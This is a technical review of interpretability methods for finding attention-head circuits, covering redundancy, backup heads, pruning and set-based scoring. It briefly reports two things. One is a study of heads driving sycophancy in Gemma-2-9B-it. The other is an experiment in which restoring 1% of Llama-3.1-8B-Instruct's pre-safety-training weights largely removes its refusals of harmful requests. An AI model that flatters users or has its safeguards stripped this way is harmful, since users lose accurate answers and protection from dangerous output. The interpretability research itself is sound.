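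Flip rates can't establish compensation or redundancy, though Lietzow and colleagues present this as an analysis of both. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 3 logits and ten heads each add 0.5 to that lead. Removing all ten flips the answer and removing any one does not, even though their effects simply add up. The same may be happening here, because removing a single head did reduce the lead, by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits. Detecting compensation would require comparing the sum of those reductions with the reduction from removing the whole group. If they matched, ranking heads by their effect on the lead would work well, and the problem would be the choice of flip rate as the metric.

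### "Substitutable" heads in a study of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for the heads responsible for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google, three personas: one agrees warmly to keep the peace, one to win approval, and one to avoid conflict. They ablated heads and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The table shows pairs of heads under the first persona.

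| Heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

Jain and colleagues call the first three pairs synergistic and the last three redundant. They describe heads 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 as "mutually substitutable" backups.

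The last three pairs look more like the cancellation example than the redundancy example. If two heads can stand in for each other, removing both should do more damage than you would expect from removing each separately, as with the name movers and their backups, but here it does much less. The joint effect in each pair is under half the sum of the separate effects, so removing both heads must have changed the output less than removing the more influential one alone. Heads whose effects oppose each other would produce this pattern.

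For small changes in the logits, KL divergence behaves much like squared error because it grows with the square of the change. Two equal effects in the same direction give a ratio of 2, unrelated effects give 1, and opposing effects give less than 1. By that standard, the pairs labelled synergistic are those whose effects point partly in the same direction. But all of these effects are tiny, and some pairs span two layers, so the later head's output may simply change because the earlier head was removed.

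Whatever the cause, it makes the ranking misleading. The effects of ablating the six highest-priority heads one at a time added up to 0.032, but ablating all six together had an effect of only 0.006, about the average effect of ablating just one of them.

### Where single ablations add up

Single ablations sometimes predict joint effects. When Jain and colleagues ablated a group of ten heads, the joint effect under the first persona was 0.070, compared with a sum of 0.072. But the same ten heads gave ratios of 1.48 and 1.27 under the other two personas. A joint effect close to the sum also doesn't show that the heads act independently. Interactions of opposite sign may have canceled out, since pairs in the same model had ratios as far apart as 1.74 and 0.16.

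Gong and colleagues found that random sets of heads were roughly additive on IOI, which suggests that strong interactions are concentrated among heads with related jobs. Additivity may not hold for the sets chosen by top-k selection, which doesn't pick heads at random and may gather several with the same job.

The three name movers show a different problem. The losses from removing each one separately added up to 0.30, almost the same as the 0.28 from removing all three together. But both figures were low because the backups compensated in every test. Scores that add up within a group are consistent with one another, but they can all still be misleading about what the group does.

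Older pruning research gives some support for trusting low importance scores. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies from 2019 in which researchers could remove most of a model's attention heads without a catastrophic loss of performance. Many heads that look unimportant alone may therefore be unimportant together, at least for the tasks in those studies.

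### How much of this is correlation?

None of these ablation results measures the similarity matrix Q, so they are evidence of interaction, not of correlation.

Gong and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement. For each head, they recorded the length of its output vector on every prompt and correlated it with the lengths of the name movers' outputs. When heads were ranked by the average size of this correlation, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time. Depth explains part of this result, since all eight backups are in layers 9 to 11. Among heads in those layers alone, the figure was 78%.

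This is evidence that name movers and backups are active on the same prompts. But the entries of Q also depend on the sign of the correlation and the directions of the vectors, and this ranking did not account for either.

In copying tests by Wang and colleagues, name movers wrote towards the name they attended to, and negative name movers wrote away from it. This suggests that entries in Q should be positive between two name movers and negative between a name mover and a negative name mover, although the answer's direction may contribute little to the full inner product. Gong and colleagues found that less than 1% of the energy of each backup's effect on the logits lay along the direction that separates the two names, so heads can push towards the same answer while almost everything else they write differs.

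The rescaling results offer another indirect clue. Rushing and Nanda suggest that ablation shortens the residual stream because components are often correlated. If a is the head's contribution and r is the rest of the stream, removing a reduces the squared length by

‖a‖² + 2a·r

The first term is always positive, so zero ablation would shorten the stream on average even if a and r were uncorrelated. Resample ablation is a better test because the replacement vector adds length too. Averaged over all tokens, the lengths of the original and replacement vectors cancel out, and any remaining reduction equals twice the covariance between a and r. Resample ablation shortened the stream on 91% of tokens, which fits a positive correlation. But those were the tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect, so its output was probably longer than usual, which could also explain the result.

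Even a complete measurement of Q in the intact model could miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. If the backup writes nothing until another head fails, its entries in Q are also all zero, even if it would replace that head perfectly. The backups in GPT-2 small are only partly dormant. They contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, and knocking out the name movers adds another 1.11, about two thirds of the new total of 1.68.

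## Does it help to choose components one after another?

Choosing components one at a time and rescoring the rest after each choice largely solves the redundancy problem. Once the set contains one copy of a signal, a second copy adds little, so its score falls. Components that are useful only together are harder to find this way, because none of them adds much until another is in the set. Researchers still use step-by-step methods because finding the best set directly is usually impractical.

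### Why not look for the best set directly?

Best-subset selection means choosing the k vectors whose weighted sum comes closest to a target. This problem is NP-hard. To see why, suppose the target is a list of 30 ones, and each candidate is a list of three ones and 27 zeros. Ten candidates can reproduce the target only if none of their ones overlap. Deciding whether ten such candidates exist is the exact cover problem, which has no known efficient general solution. Individual scores don't help, because every candidate has the same keep-one score of 0.1.

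NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Guo, Zhu and Fan (2021), in *Best subset selection is robust against design dependence*, cite work that used mixed-integer optimisation, a general technique for problems with yes-or-no choices, to find near-optimal sets among thousands of variables within minutes. Researchers may therefore be able to find a near-optimal set of neurons in a single layer, since Q contains everything needed to calculate the fidelity of any set. No such matrix exists for a circuit that spans several layers. Researchers have to run the model to test each set, so they need methods that test far fewer sets.

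### Forward selection and matching pursuit

*Forward selection* starts with an empty set. At each step, it adds the component that most raises the set's fidelity once all the multipliers are refitted. The table shows how much each candidate would add in the redundancy and cancellation examples.

| Example | Step | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.346 | 0.038 | a₁ (tied with a₂) |
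| Redundancy | 2 | – | 0 | 0.346 | 0.038 | a₃ |
| Cancellation | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.2 | – | a₃ |
| Cancellation | 2 | 0.08 | 0 | – | – | a₁ |

In the redundancy example, doubling a₁ reproduces all the shared signal, so a₂'s score drops to zero and forward selection finds the best pair. In the cancellation example, forward selection chooses a₃ and a₁, with a fidelity of 0.28, although a₁ and a₂ would give 0.8. Adding a₂ at a third step would raise fidelity by 0.72, but a researcher who wants two components stops before then.

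*Orthogonal matching pursuit*, a method from signal processing, repeatedly adds the component that correlates most strongly with the *residual*, the part of the output that the current set can't reproduce. It refits the multipliers after each addition. It makes the same choices as forward selection in both examples.

Matching pursuit and forward selection can choose different components when a candidate overlaps with those already in the set. If a₃ in the cancellation example is 0.31w instead of 0.5w, both methods start with a₁, leaving a residual of 0.9v − 0.3u + 0.31w. Matching pursuit then adds a₃, because it correlates slightly more with the residual than a₂ does, and reaches a fidelity of 0.18. Forward selection adds a₂, which cancels the unwanted u in a₁, and reaches 0.91.

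Zhu, Zhang and Xia (2025), in *Best Subset Selection*, trace this kind of mistake to what the correlation score leaves out. It measures how much a new variable helps while the other multipliers stay fixed, and ignores the further gain from refitting them. They propose a score that includes both:

gain = (inner product of candidate and residual)² / (energy of the part of the candidate that the current set can't reproduce)

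The usual score divides by the candidate's whole energy. Dividing by the energy of only the new part raises the score of a₂ from 0.09 to 0.9, because its whole energy is 9 and its new part has an energy of 0.9. The score of a₃ stays at 0.096. This rule always picks the component that forward selection would pick. It takes little more computation than matching pursuit because it reuses a matrix inverse from the previous refit.

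### What forward selection guarantees

How badly forward selection can fail depends on how much more a group of components adds together than its members add separately. Das and Kempe measure this with the *submodularity ratio*:

γ = smallest value of (sum of separate gains) / (joint gain)

The minimum covers every group of up to k components and every starting set drawn from those that forward selection chose. Forward selection then achieves at least this fraction of the best set's fidelity:

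1 − e^(−γ)

When γ is 1, the guarantee is 63%. In the cancellation example, a₁ and a₂ add 0.08 and 0 separately but 0.8 together, so γ is 0.1 and the guarantee is about 10%. Forward selection achieves 35% in this example.

Das and Kempe also prove that γ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Since a₁ and a₂ have a correlation of −0.95, that eigenvalue is about 0.05. The eigenvalue is small because the two contributions nearly cancel when scaled to equal energy and added. The signal v appears only in the small remainder, so neither component alone shows much of it.

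A small eigenvalue doesn't always make forward selection fail. If the two copies in the redundancy example have a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, but γ is 1 and forward selection finds the best pair. The eigenvalue is small because the copies differ only slightly, and the output doesn't depend on that difference.

Das and Kempe introduced γ partly because greedy methods often worked well on data whose correlation matrices had eigenvalues near zero. Older guarantees were based on the largest correlation between any two variables, and usually stopped applying once that correlation exceeded roughly 1/k, where k is the number of variables selected, or 0.1 for a set of ten. In Das and Kempe's experiments, γ was considerably larger than the smallest eigenvalue and predicted performance better.

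The guarantee for matching pursuit is weaker because it multiplies γ by the smallest eigenvalue. In the cancellation example, this lowers the guarantee from about 10% to 0.5%.

### Removing components instead

*Backward elimination* starts with every component and repeatedly removes the one whose removal does the least damage after the others compensate. In the redundancy example, it first removes one copy of u, which does no damage. The other copy's leave-one-out score then jumps from 0 to 0.615, so the method removes a₄ next and keeps the best pair. It also finds the best pair in the cancellation example, because removing a₃ does the least damage. But if it continues until one component remains, it wrongly keeps a₁ instead of a₃, as the leave-one-out ranking does.

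Some algorithms alternate between adding and removing components, which lets them correct early mistakes. Zhu and colleagues also derived an exact score for removals, and report that using both scores improved existing algorithms on several kinds of problem. In the cancellation example, an algorithm that has chosen a₃ and a₁ can add a₂, drop a₃ and end with the best pair.

These swaps can still fail when both members of a cancelling pair are outside the set. Suppose the cancellation example has a fourth component, a₄ = 0.4t, where t is orthogonal to u, v and w. Forward selection chooses a₃ and a₄, with a joint fidelity of 0.29. The best component to add next is a₁, but without a₂ it's the least useful of the three, so the algorithm immediately drops it. The best pair is still a₁ and a₂, with a fidelity of 0.71.

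### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Pruning researchers faced the same choice between fixed and updated scores more than thirty years ago. Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed Optimal Brain Damage in 1990 as an improvement on removing the smallest weights. In a fully trained network, small changes to the weights have almost no first-order effect on the training error. Removing a set of weights therefore raises the error by approximately

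½ × (sum of Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all i and j in the set)

where w contains the weights and H is the Hessian of the error with respect to them. This has the same form as the cost of removing components without compensation, with ½Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ in place of qᵢⱼ.

Optimal Brain Damage assumes that the off-diagonal entries of H are zero, which greatly reduces the computation needed for H. Each weight then has a score of ½Hₖₖwₖ², and the estimated increase in loss from removing a set of weights is the sum of their scores. If the assumption were true, ranking weights by score would find the best set to remove. *S³* (2026), a general framework for pruning in structured patterns, extends the score to blocks of weights and keeps the k highest-scoring blocks.

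Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the off-diagonal entries. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, scores a weight by

wₖ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

Optimal Brain Surgeon scores each weight by the estimated increase in error from removing it when the other weights are adjusted to compensate as well as possible. It removes the lowest-scoring weight, adjusts the others and then rescores them. For a single output of a linear layer under squared error, this score is proportional to the leave-one-out score with compensation, so the method is backward elimination applied to weights.

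Hassibi and Stork report that magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights. One test used a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, trained on XOR. According to the survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Optimal Brain Surgeon was better than either method at identifying which weights to delete.

### What later pruning methods kept

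The full Hessian is far too large for modern networks. One MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, so it has over two million weights and a Hessian with more than five trillion entries. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) instead measures the error at the layer's own output. The Hessian then consists of identical blocks, one per output, and each block contains the average product of every pair of the layer's inputs. For the GPT-2 layer, a block has about 590,000 entries, which a computer can easily invert.

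Later methods kept different parts of Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. According to *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), Fisher pruning estimates second derivatives from gradients and, like Optimal Brain Damage, keeps only the diagonal. *Thanos* (2025), a method for compressing language models, scores weights and adjusts the remaining ones as Optimal Brain Surgeon did.

Some methods use the Surgeon's score without its repeated rescoring. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes a version that ranks all the connections once, removes the lowest-ranked in a single pass and then adjusts the rest. A single pass can remove two connections that are near-copies of each other, which brings back the redundancy problem. Adjusting the remaining weights can't restore the lost signal if none of them carries it.

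*Fast as CHITA* (2023) criticises this family of methods for scoring weights one at a time and ignoring interactions among the weights they remove. Yu and colleagues address this by choosing a set of weights to remove together, which outperformed other selection methods when they removed a large share of the weights. Their way of adjusting the remaining weights also helped when another method had chosen which ones to remove. *Fast as CHITA* calls the gains impressive but notes that the method needs the full Hessian.

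### ACDC removes edges in a fixed order

The best-known step-by-step method for finding circuits is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges:

1. Replace the value on one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.
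2. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the current circuit's.
3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

Each test therefore reflects earlier removals. On the task of completing a war's end date, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

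Backward elimination looks for the least damaging edge before each removal, which could take about 500 million tests for 32,000 edges. ACDC tests each edge at most once, but its result depends on the order of the tests.

Conmy and colleagues study a one-layer model in which two heads feed an OR gate. Their method, ACDC, removes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, while a gradient-based ranking finds neither.

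Order also mattered in a small trained model with two layers of eight heads. ACDC normally tests higher-numbered heads first, but Conmy and colleagues got better results on repeated text by starting with lower-numbered ones. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so the improvement isn't evidence about how the model works. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that order significantly affects ACDC's performance.

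Another difficulty is that the threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so small amounts of damage from thousands of removals can add up. The threshold also has to be very low for ACDC to find the negative name movers on IOI. When Conmy and colleagues used logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC didn't find them at all.

Even so, ACDC can do much better than a ranking. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested Pythia models on predicting the next word when a sequence of random words begins to repeat. In the models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while top-k circuits of the same size, based on a form of attribution patching, kept 2% to 15%. The researchers point out that the top-scoring edges may not connect to one another, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from rescoring.

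Repeated ACDC runs in the same study, which varied how common the words were and used new samples each time, produced different circuits. The edges found in most conditions still recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model, so many of the remaining edges may be interchangeable. If either of two edges is enough, small differences in the data can determine which one ACDC removes first.

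ACDC is also slow. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that it requires many forward passes, whereas attribution patching requires far less compute but can miss important interactions.

### Looking for backups after removing the main heads

ACDC can reveal a backup by chance, if it happens to remove the main component first. Gong and colleagues do this deliberately with *conditional co-ablation*. A researcher supplies a *primary set* S, such as the three name movers, and the method scores every other head u by

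score(u) = (size of u's effect after S is ablated) − (size of u's effect in the intact model)

The effect of u is the change in every token's logit when the researcher ablates u. Its size is the variance of those changes across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. This measure excludes shifts that are equal across all logits, since they don't change the predictions, and gives little weight to tokens with low probability.

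The subtraction separates backup heads from heads that always matter. A head scores high if its effect appears only after S is removed, and near zero if its effect is large in both conditions.

The second condition matters because a fully dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model, as Gong and colleagues proved. They constructed a model in which S normally supplies a vector w to the logits. Component b supplies w only when S is missing, and component n never affects the logits. In the intact model, b and n have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score based only on these must be the same for both. After S is removed, ablating b removes w, while ablating n still has no effect.

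They also prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits is the sum of all its interactions with S. If S consists of three name movers, that sum includes the head's interactions with each name mover, with each pair and with all three together, seven in total. The method measures the sum without testing each combination. Scoring 144 heads in GPT-2 small took 5.7 seconds, and 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes.

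On IOI, conditional co-ablation recovered the eight documented backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, meaning a random backup head ranked above a random other head about 94% of the time. The best score computed on the intact model had an AUC of 0.665. Scoring heads only after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, reached 0.758.

To test whether any similar damage would expose the backups, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads. They chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the model's behaviour and output. Using each of these as the primary set gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the method was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular.

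The AUC may overstate how well the method works, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads with large direct effects. The next two tests don't use those labels. In the first, the researchers ablated the name movers and held eight selected heads at their outputs from the intact model, so those heads couldn't compensate. In the second, they added the eight heads to a circuit without backups and measured its *incompleteness*, which is the gap between the circuit and the full model in how far the logit difference drops when the name movers are removed.

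| How the eight heads were chosen | Further loss when held fixed | Incompleteness after adding them |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Effect after removal only | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| At random | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Incompleteness started at 0.47. The documented circuit lowered it to 0.30, and conditional co-ablation lowered it further. Scoring heads only by their effect after removal lowered it further still, but holding the heads chosen this way fixed did almost no additional damage. These heads make the circuit's total response look right but do little of the compensation themselves. Low incompleteness is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the real backups, and the first test is more persuasive.

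Results on other behaviours were positive but weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with the amount of repair each head performed in 12 further cases. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. They also used the method to complete circuits for repeated text in eight other models. The chosen heads did better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

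Conditional co-ablation can extend a partly known circuit but can't find one from scratch, because it needs the right primary set in advance. A leave-one-out ranking is a poor way to find that set, since backup heads compensate when a main head is removed and make it look less important too. Wang and colleagues measured what each head writes directly to the output, but this finds only heads that affect the output directly.

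### Searching better with the same scores

Nikankin and colleagues improved the search for a circuit but left the scores fixed. The usual greedy method works backwards from the output, adding high-scoring edges that connect to components already in the circuit. Because it evaluates only the next connection, it can miss a strong edge early in the model that depends on a weak one later.

They replaced this method with *integer linear programming*, which finds the best solution to a problem with yes-or-no choices and linear constraints. Each edge e has a score a(e) and a variable xₑ, which is 1 if the circuit includes the edge and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximises

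sum of a(e) · xₑ

while using at most k edges. Other constraints require every component in the circuit to have an incoming and an outgoing edge, apart from the input and output.

This guarantees the highest total score of any circuit that meets the constraints, but the total still treats each edge's score as independent of the others. Applied to the redundancy example without graph constraints, the same objective selects both copies of u, because their keep-one scores add up to 1.23, although their joint fidelity is only 0.615. The pair with the highest joint fidelity has a total of 0.96, so even a perfect optimiser would not select it.

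The gains were correspondingly modest. Nikankin and colleagues tested three models on up to three tasks, measuring both how well the circuit performed and how closely it matched the full model. On the validation data, integer programming alone beat the greedy method in only 5 of 12 comparisons. Combined with changes to how the researchers chose or filtered edges by sign, it did better in 8 of 12 comparisons on the test data. For GPT-2 on IOI, the mismatch with the full model fell only from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

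On one of the measures, improving the scores helped more consistently than changing the search method. The researchers recomputed each edge's score on ten resamples of the data, averaged the results and discarded edges whose scores had an uncertain sign. With the ordinary greedy search, this raised the circuit's performance in all six validation settings, whereas integer programming alone raised it in two. Averaging makes individual scores less noisy, but it can't show that two edges carry the same signal.

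## Does scoring whole sets beat ranking single components?

Current evidence suggests that scoring whole sets works only slightly better than ranking single components. In the broadest comparison so far, a method that scores attention heads in sets barely outperformed patching heads one at a time and ranking them by signed effect. Set-based methods have a much clearer lead over fast gradient approximations, but part of that lead doesn't come from scoring sets.

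### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To compute it for a layer, we add the components one at a time in a random order and credit each with the fidelity it adds. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. A keep-one score uses only the orders in which the component comes first, and a leave-one-out score uses only those in which it comes last.

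In the redundancy example, each copy of u adds 0.615 if it comes before the other copy and nothing if it comes after, so its Shapley score is the average, 0.308. The ranking finds the best pair only because 0.308 happens to fall between the scores of a₃ and a₄. The table shows which pair a Shapley ranking keeps when the size of a₃ changes, in one row, and when the number of copies changes, in another.

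| Layer | Each copy | a₃ | a₄ | Pair kept | Fidelity | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 copies, a₃ = 1.5v | 0.308 | 0.346 | 0.038 | a₃ and a copy | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 copies, a₃ = 1.2v | 0.351 | 0.253 | 0.044 | Both copies | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 20 copies of 0.1u, a₃ = 1.5v | 0.031 | 0.346 | 0.038 | a₃ and a₄ | 0.38 | 0.96 |

With two copies and a smaller a₃, the ranking fills the set with duplicates. When there are 20 copies, each gets so little credit that the ranking leaves them all out, and the set loses the layer's largest signal. A Shapley value is a component's fair share of the credit, but it doesn't measure how much the component would add to the particular set a researcher keeps.

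Without compensation, the Shapley value has a simple formula. Each pair's interaction splits equally between its two members, which gives

Shapley value of i = (Σⱼ qᵢⱼ) / (sum of all entries of Q)

The numerator is the row sum that Kashyap and colleagues use to score channels in image networks. In the cancellation example, this formula gives a₁, a₂ and a₃ scores of 0.8, 0 and 0.2. Adding a₂ after a₁ raises the success measure by 7.2, and adding it before a₁ lowers the measure by 7.2, so its average credit is zero. Keeping the two top-ranked components, a₁ and a₃, gives a far worse result than keeping nothing.

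Computing exact Shapley values for GPT-2 small's 144 heads would require testing about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, so researchers sample subsets instead. Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method cited by Gong and colleagues, averages a neuron's effect over many sets of other neurons.

### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, also measure components in random company. Their method, COAR, has four steps for each input:

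1. Ablate a random fraction α of the components.
2. Record the margin by which the correct class's logit beats the highest wrong one.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of components left on.

Each component's score is its coefficient in the regression. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, the researchers ran 100,000 ablations, each covering 5% of the filters.

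The regression has no interaction terms, so the effects of interactions end up in the individual coefficients. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is the wrong form for a network whose components interact. The regression still predicted the effects of new random ablations well, and did better than leave-one-out scores and three gradient-based methods on all three image classifiers they tested.

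For a single layer under squared error without compensation, we can work out what the coefficients measure. If each component is ablated independently with probability α, the coefficient of component i is

qᵢᵢ + 2α × (sum of qᵢⱼ over the other components)

This score is the leave-one-out score when α is close to 0 and the keep-one score when α is close to 1. At α = ½ it is the row sum, so it ranks components in the same order as the Shapley value. At α = 0.05, each off-diagonal entry has a tenth of the weight it has in the Shapley value, although thousands of small entries can still add up.

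The choice of α can therefore change which components a researcher keeps. In the cancellation example, α = 0.05 gives a₁, a₂ and a₃ scores of 9.1, 8.1 and 0.25, so the researcher keeps the best pair, a₁ and a₂. With α = 0.5, the scores are 1, 0 and 0.25, so the researcher keeps a₁ and a₃.

Predictions that are accurate for random ablations can still be inaccurate for the sets that a ranking selects. When a random 5% of filters are ablated, any two filters are ablated together in about 1 of every 400 samples, so a strong interaction between them would hardly affect the average accuracy of the predictions. But if a researcher ablates everything outside the top k, including both filters, the interaction occurs every time.

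### Learned masks

A mask gives each component a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) applies this to edges, the connections between components. A mask value of 0.3 makes an edge carry 30% of its clean value and 70% of its corrupted one. Training changes only the mask, not the model's weights, to bring the circuit's predictions close to the full model's while pushing towards a target number of edges. At the end, a threshold turns each mask value into 0 or 1. Each update depends on the current mask values of all the other edges, so an edge stops being useful once another edge supplies the same signal.

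Bhaskar and colleagues compared methods on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, removing 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. With 200 examples, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for attribution patching. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, ACDC took 5.2 hours and attribution patching took 21 seconds. On a single-template version of IOI, where the simpler methods did well, Edge Pruning had little advantage except in very small circuits.

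These results favour choosing edges jointly, but neither comparison isolates the effect of joint selection. Attribution patching only estimates each edge's effect, and ACDC removes edges in a fixed order. A fair test would also include a ranking by exact patching effects.

Edge Pruning needs a new training run for each circuit size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train one set of scores for all sizes. At each step, they draw a random budget k and set the mask value of component i to

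σ(sᵢ + c), with c chosen so that the values add up to k

where sᵢ is the component's score and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then update the scores to preserve the model's behaviour at that budget. Over many steps, the components that matter at the smallest budgets tend to rise to the top.

The researchers tested this on 12 combinations of model and task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Their main measure was CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept. Matryoshka attribution averaged 2.06 and beat exact patching with noising in all 12 cases, by an average of 0.92. Two other mask methods came within 0.21 of Matryoshka attribution when the researchers trained separate masks for different sizes, so most of the gain over patching is not specific to Matryoshka attribution.

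Matryoshka attribution's CPR of 2.06 means that its circuits' average logit difference was about twice the full model's. A circuit can exceed the full model by leaving out components that push against the right answer, so Arora and colleagues add a second measure, Compactness. It counts how often the circuit's output favors the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On the validation data, Matryoshka attribution scored 0.48 on Compactness, integrated gradients (which averages gradients between the corrupted and clean inputs) scored 0.47, and exact noising scored 0.41. The gap between Matryoshka attribution and integrated gradients was much larger on CPR, at 2.06 to 1.30.

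Scoring whole sets showed a clearer advantage in a separate experiment. Arora and colleagues looked for the weight changes that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests, and restored 1% of the model's weights to their values before the training that produced those changes. Restoring weights selected with Matryoshka attribution raised the model's score on a test of harmful answers from 2.6 to 84.0, while its instruction-following score fell only from 74.7 to 71.7. Restoring the same number of weights selected with a gradient ranking trained on the same objective raised the harmful-answer score to just 59.5 and cut the instruction-following score to 47.5.

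### Stopping the backups from responding

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) starts from a puzzle about causation called *preemption*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw seems to have made no difference. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so that the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

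In a language model, backup name movers can compensate when the primary name movers are patched. To prevent this, the researchers hold some components downstream of the patched ones at their pre-patch values. They call these fixed components *witnesses*. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, noising without witnesses gave the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14. With witnesses, the primaries scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

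The backups' score of 0.74 appears to come from patching them as a group, where many small effects can add up. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Gong and colleagues, who found that ablating heads one at a time barely distinguished backups from other heads (an AUC of 0.603). The backups are also partly active in the intact model, so patching them together removes a signal the model is already using.

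The experiments also differ in method. Gong and colleagues zero a head and measure the change across all tokens, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues swap in values from a prompt with a different name and measure only the logit difference. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also ranked four backups near the top in a similar noising experiment, even though it patched them one at a time.

Researchers rarely know in advance which witnesses to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over randomly chosen ones. Pinning can also hide indirect effects. If every later head is pinned, a head can affect the output only directly or through MLP blocks. S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name-mover heads attend, would then score much lower.

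### How JuntaLearner ranks heads

Sampling enough sets and witnesses to score every head this way would be slow in a large model. JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose, instead learns which sets are worth testing. Every head starts with the same inclusion score, and each training step works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the inclusion scores and take the k highest heads as a set. Repeat to get several sets.
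2. Pin some downstream heads as witnesses, if the chosen settings call for any.
3. Patch each whole set with values from the alternative prompt and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Raise the inclusion scores of heads that make the loss larger.

The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 for GPT-2 small. A large set can contain both a name mover and its backups, so patching it reveals their joint effect. Smaller sets then help to separate the heads that matter from those that merely shared a set with them. Training moves to the next size when the leading heads stop changing or the time allowed for that size runs out.

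JuntaLearner makes its final ranking by adding up each head's gradients over the whole run, after rescaling each step and capping unusually large values. The researchers describe the rescaling and capping as engineering choices that don't follow from their theory. The top ℓ heads form the circuit of size ℓ. The ranking doesn't use the inclusion scores because the optimiser gives every score updates of roughly the same size, so a head with a large effect on a few steps can end with the same score as one that has a small effect on every step.

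### Fifteen comparisons

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on IOI, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated text, and tracking which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness and two other quantities:

- **Removal effect** is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every head.
- **Specificity** is the removal effect minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

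The table shows averages over the 15 combinations of model and task. The scores give extra weight to small circuits.

| Method | Removal effect | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, absolute | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
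| Attribution patching, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

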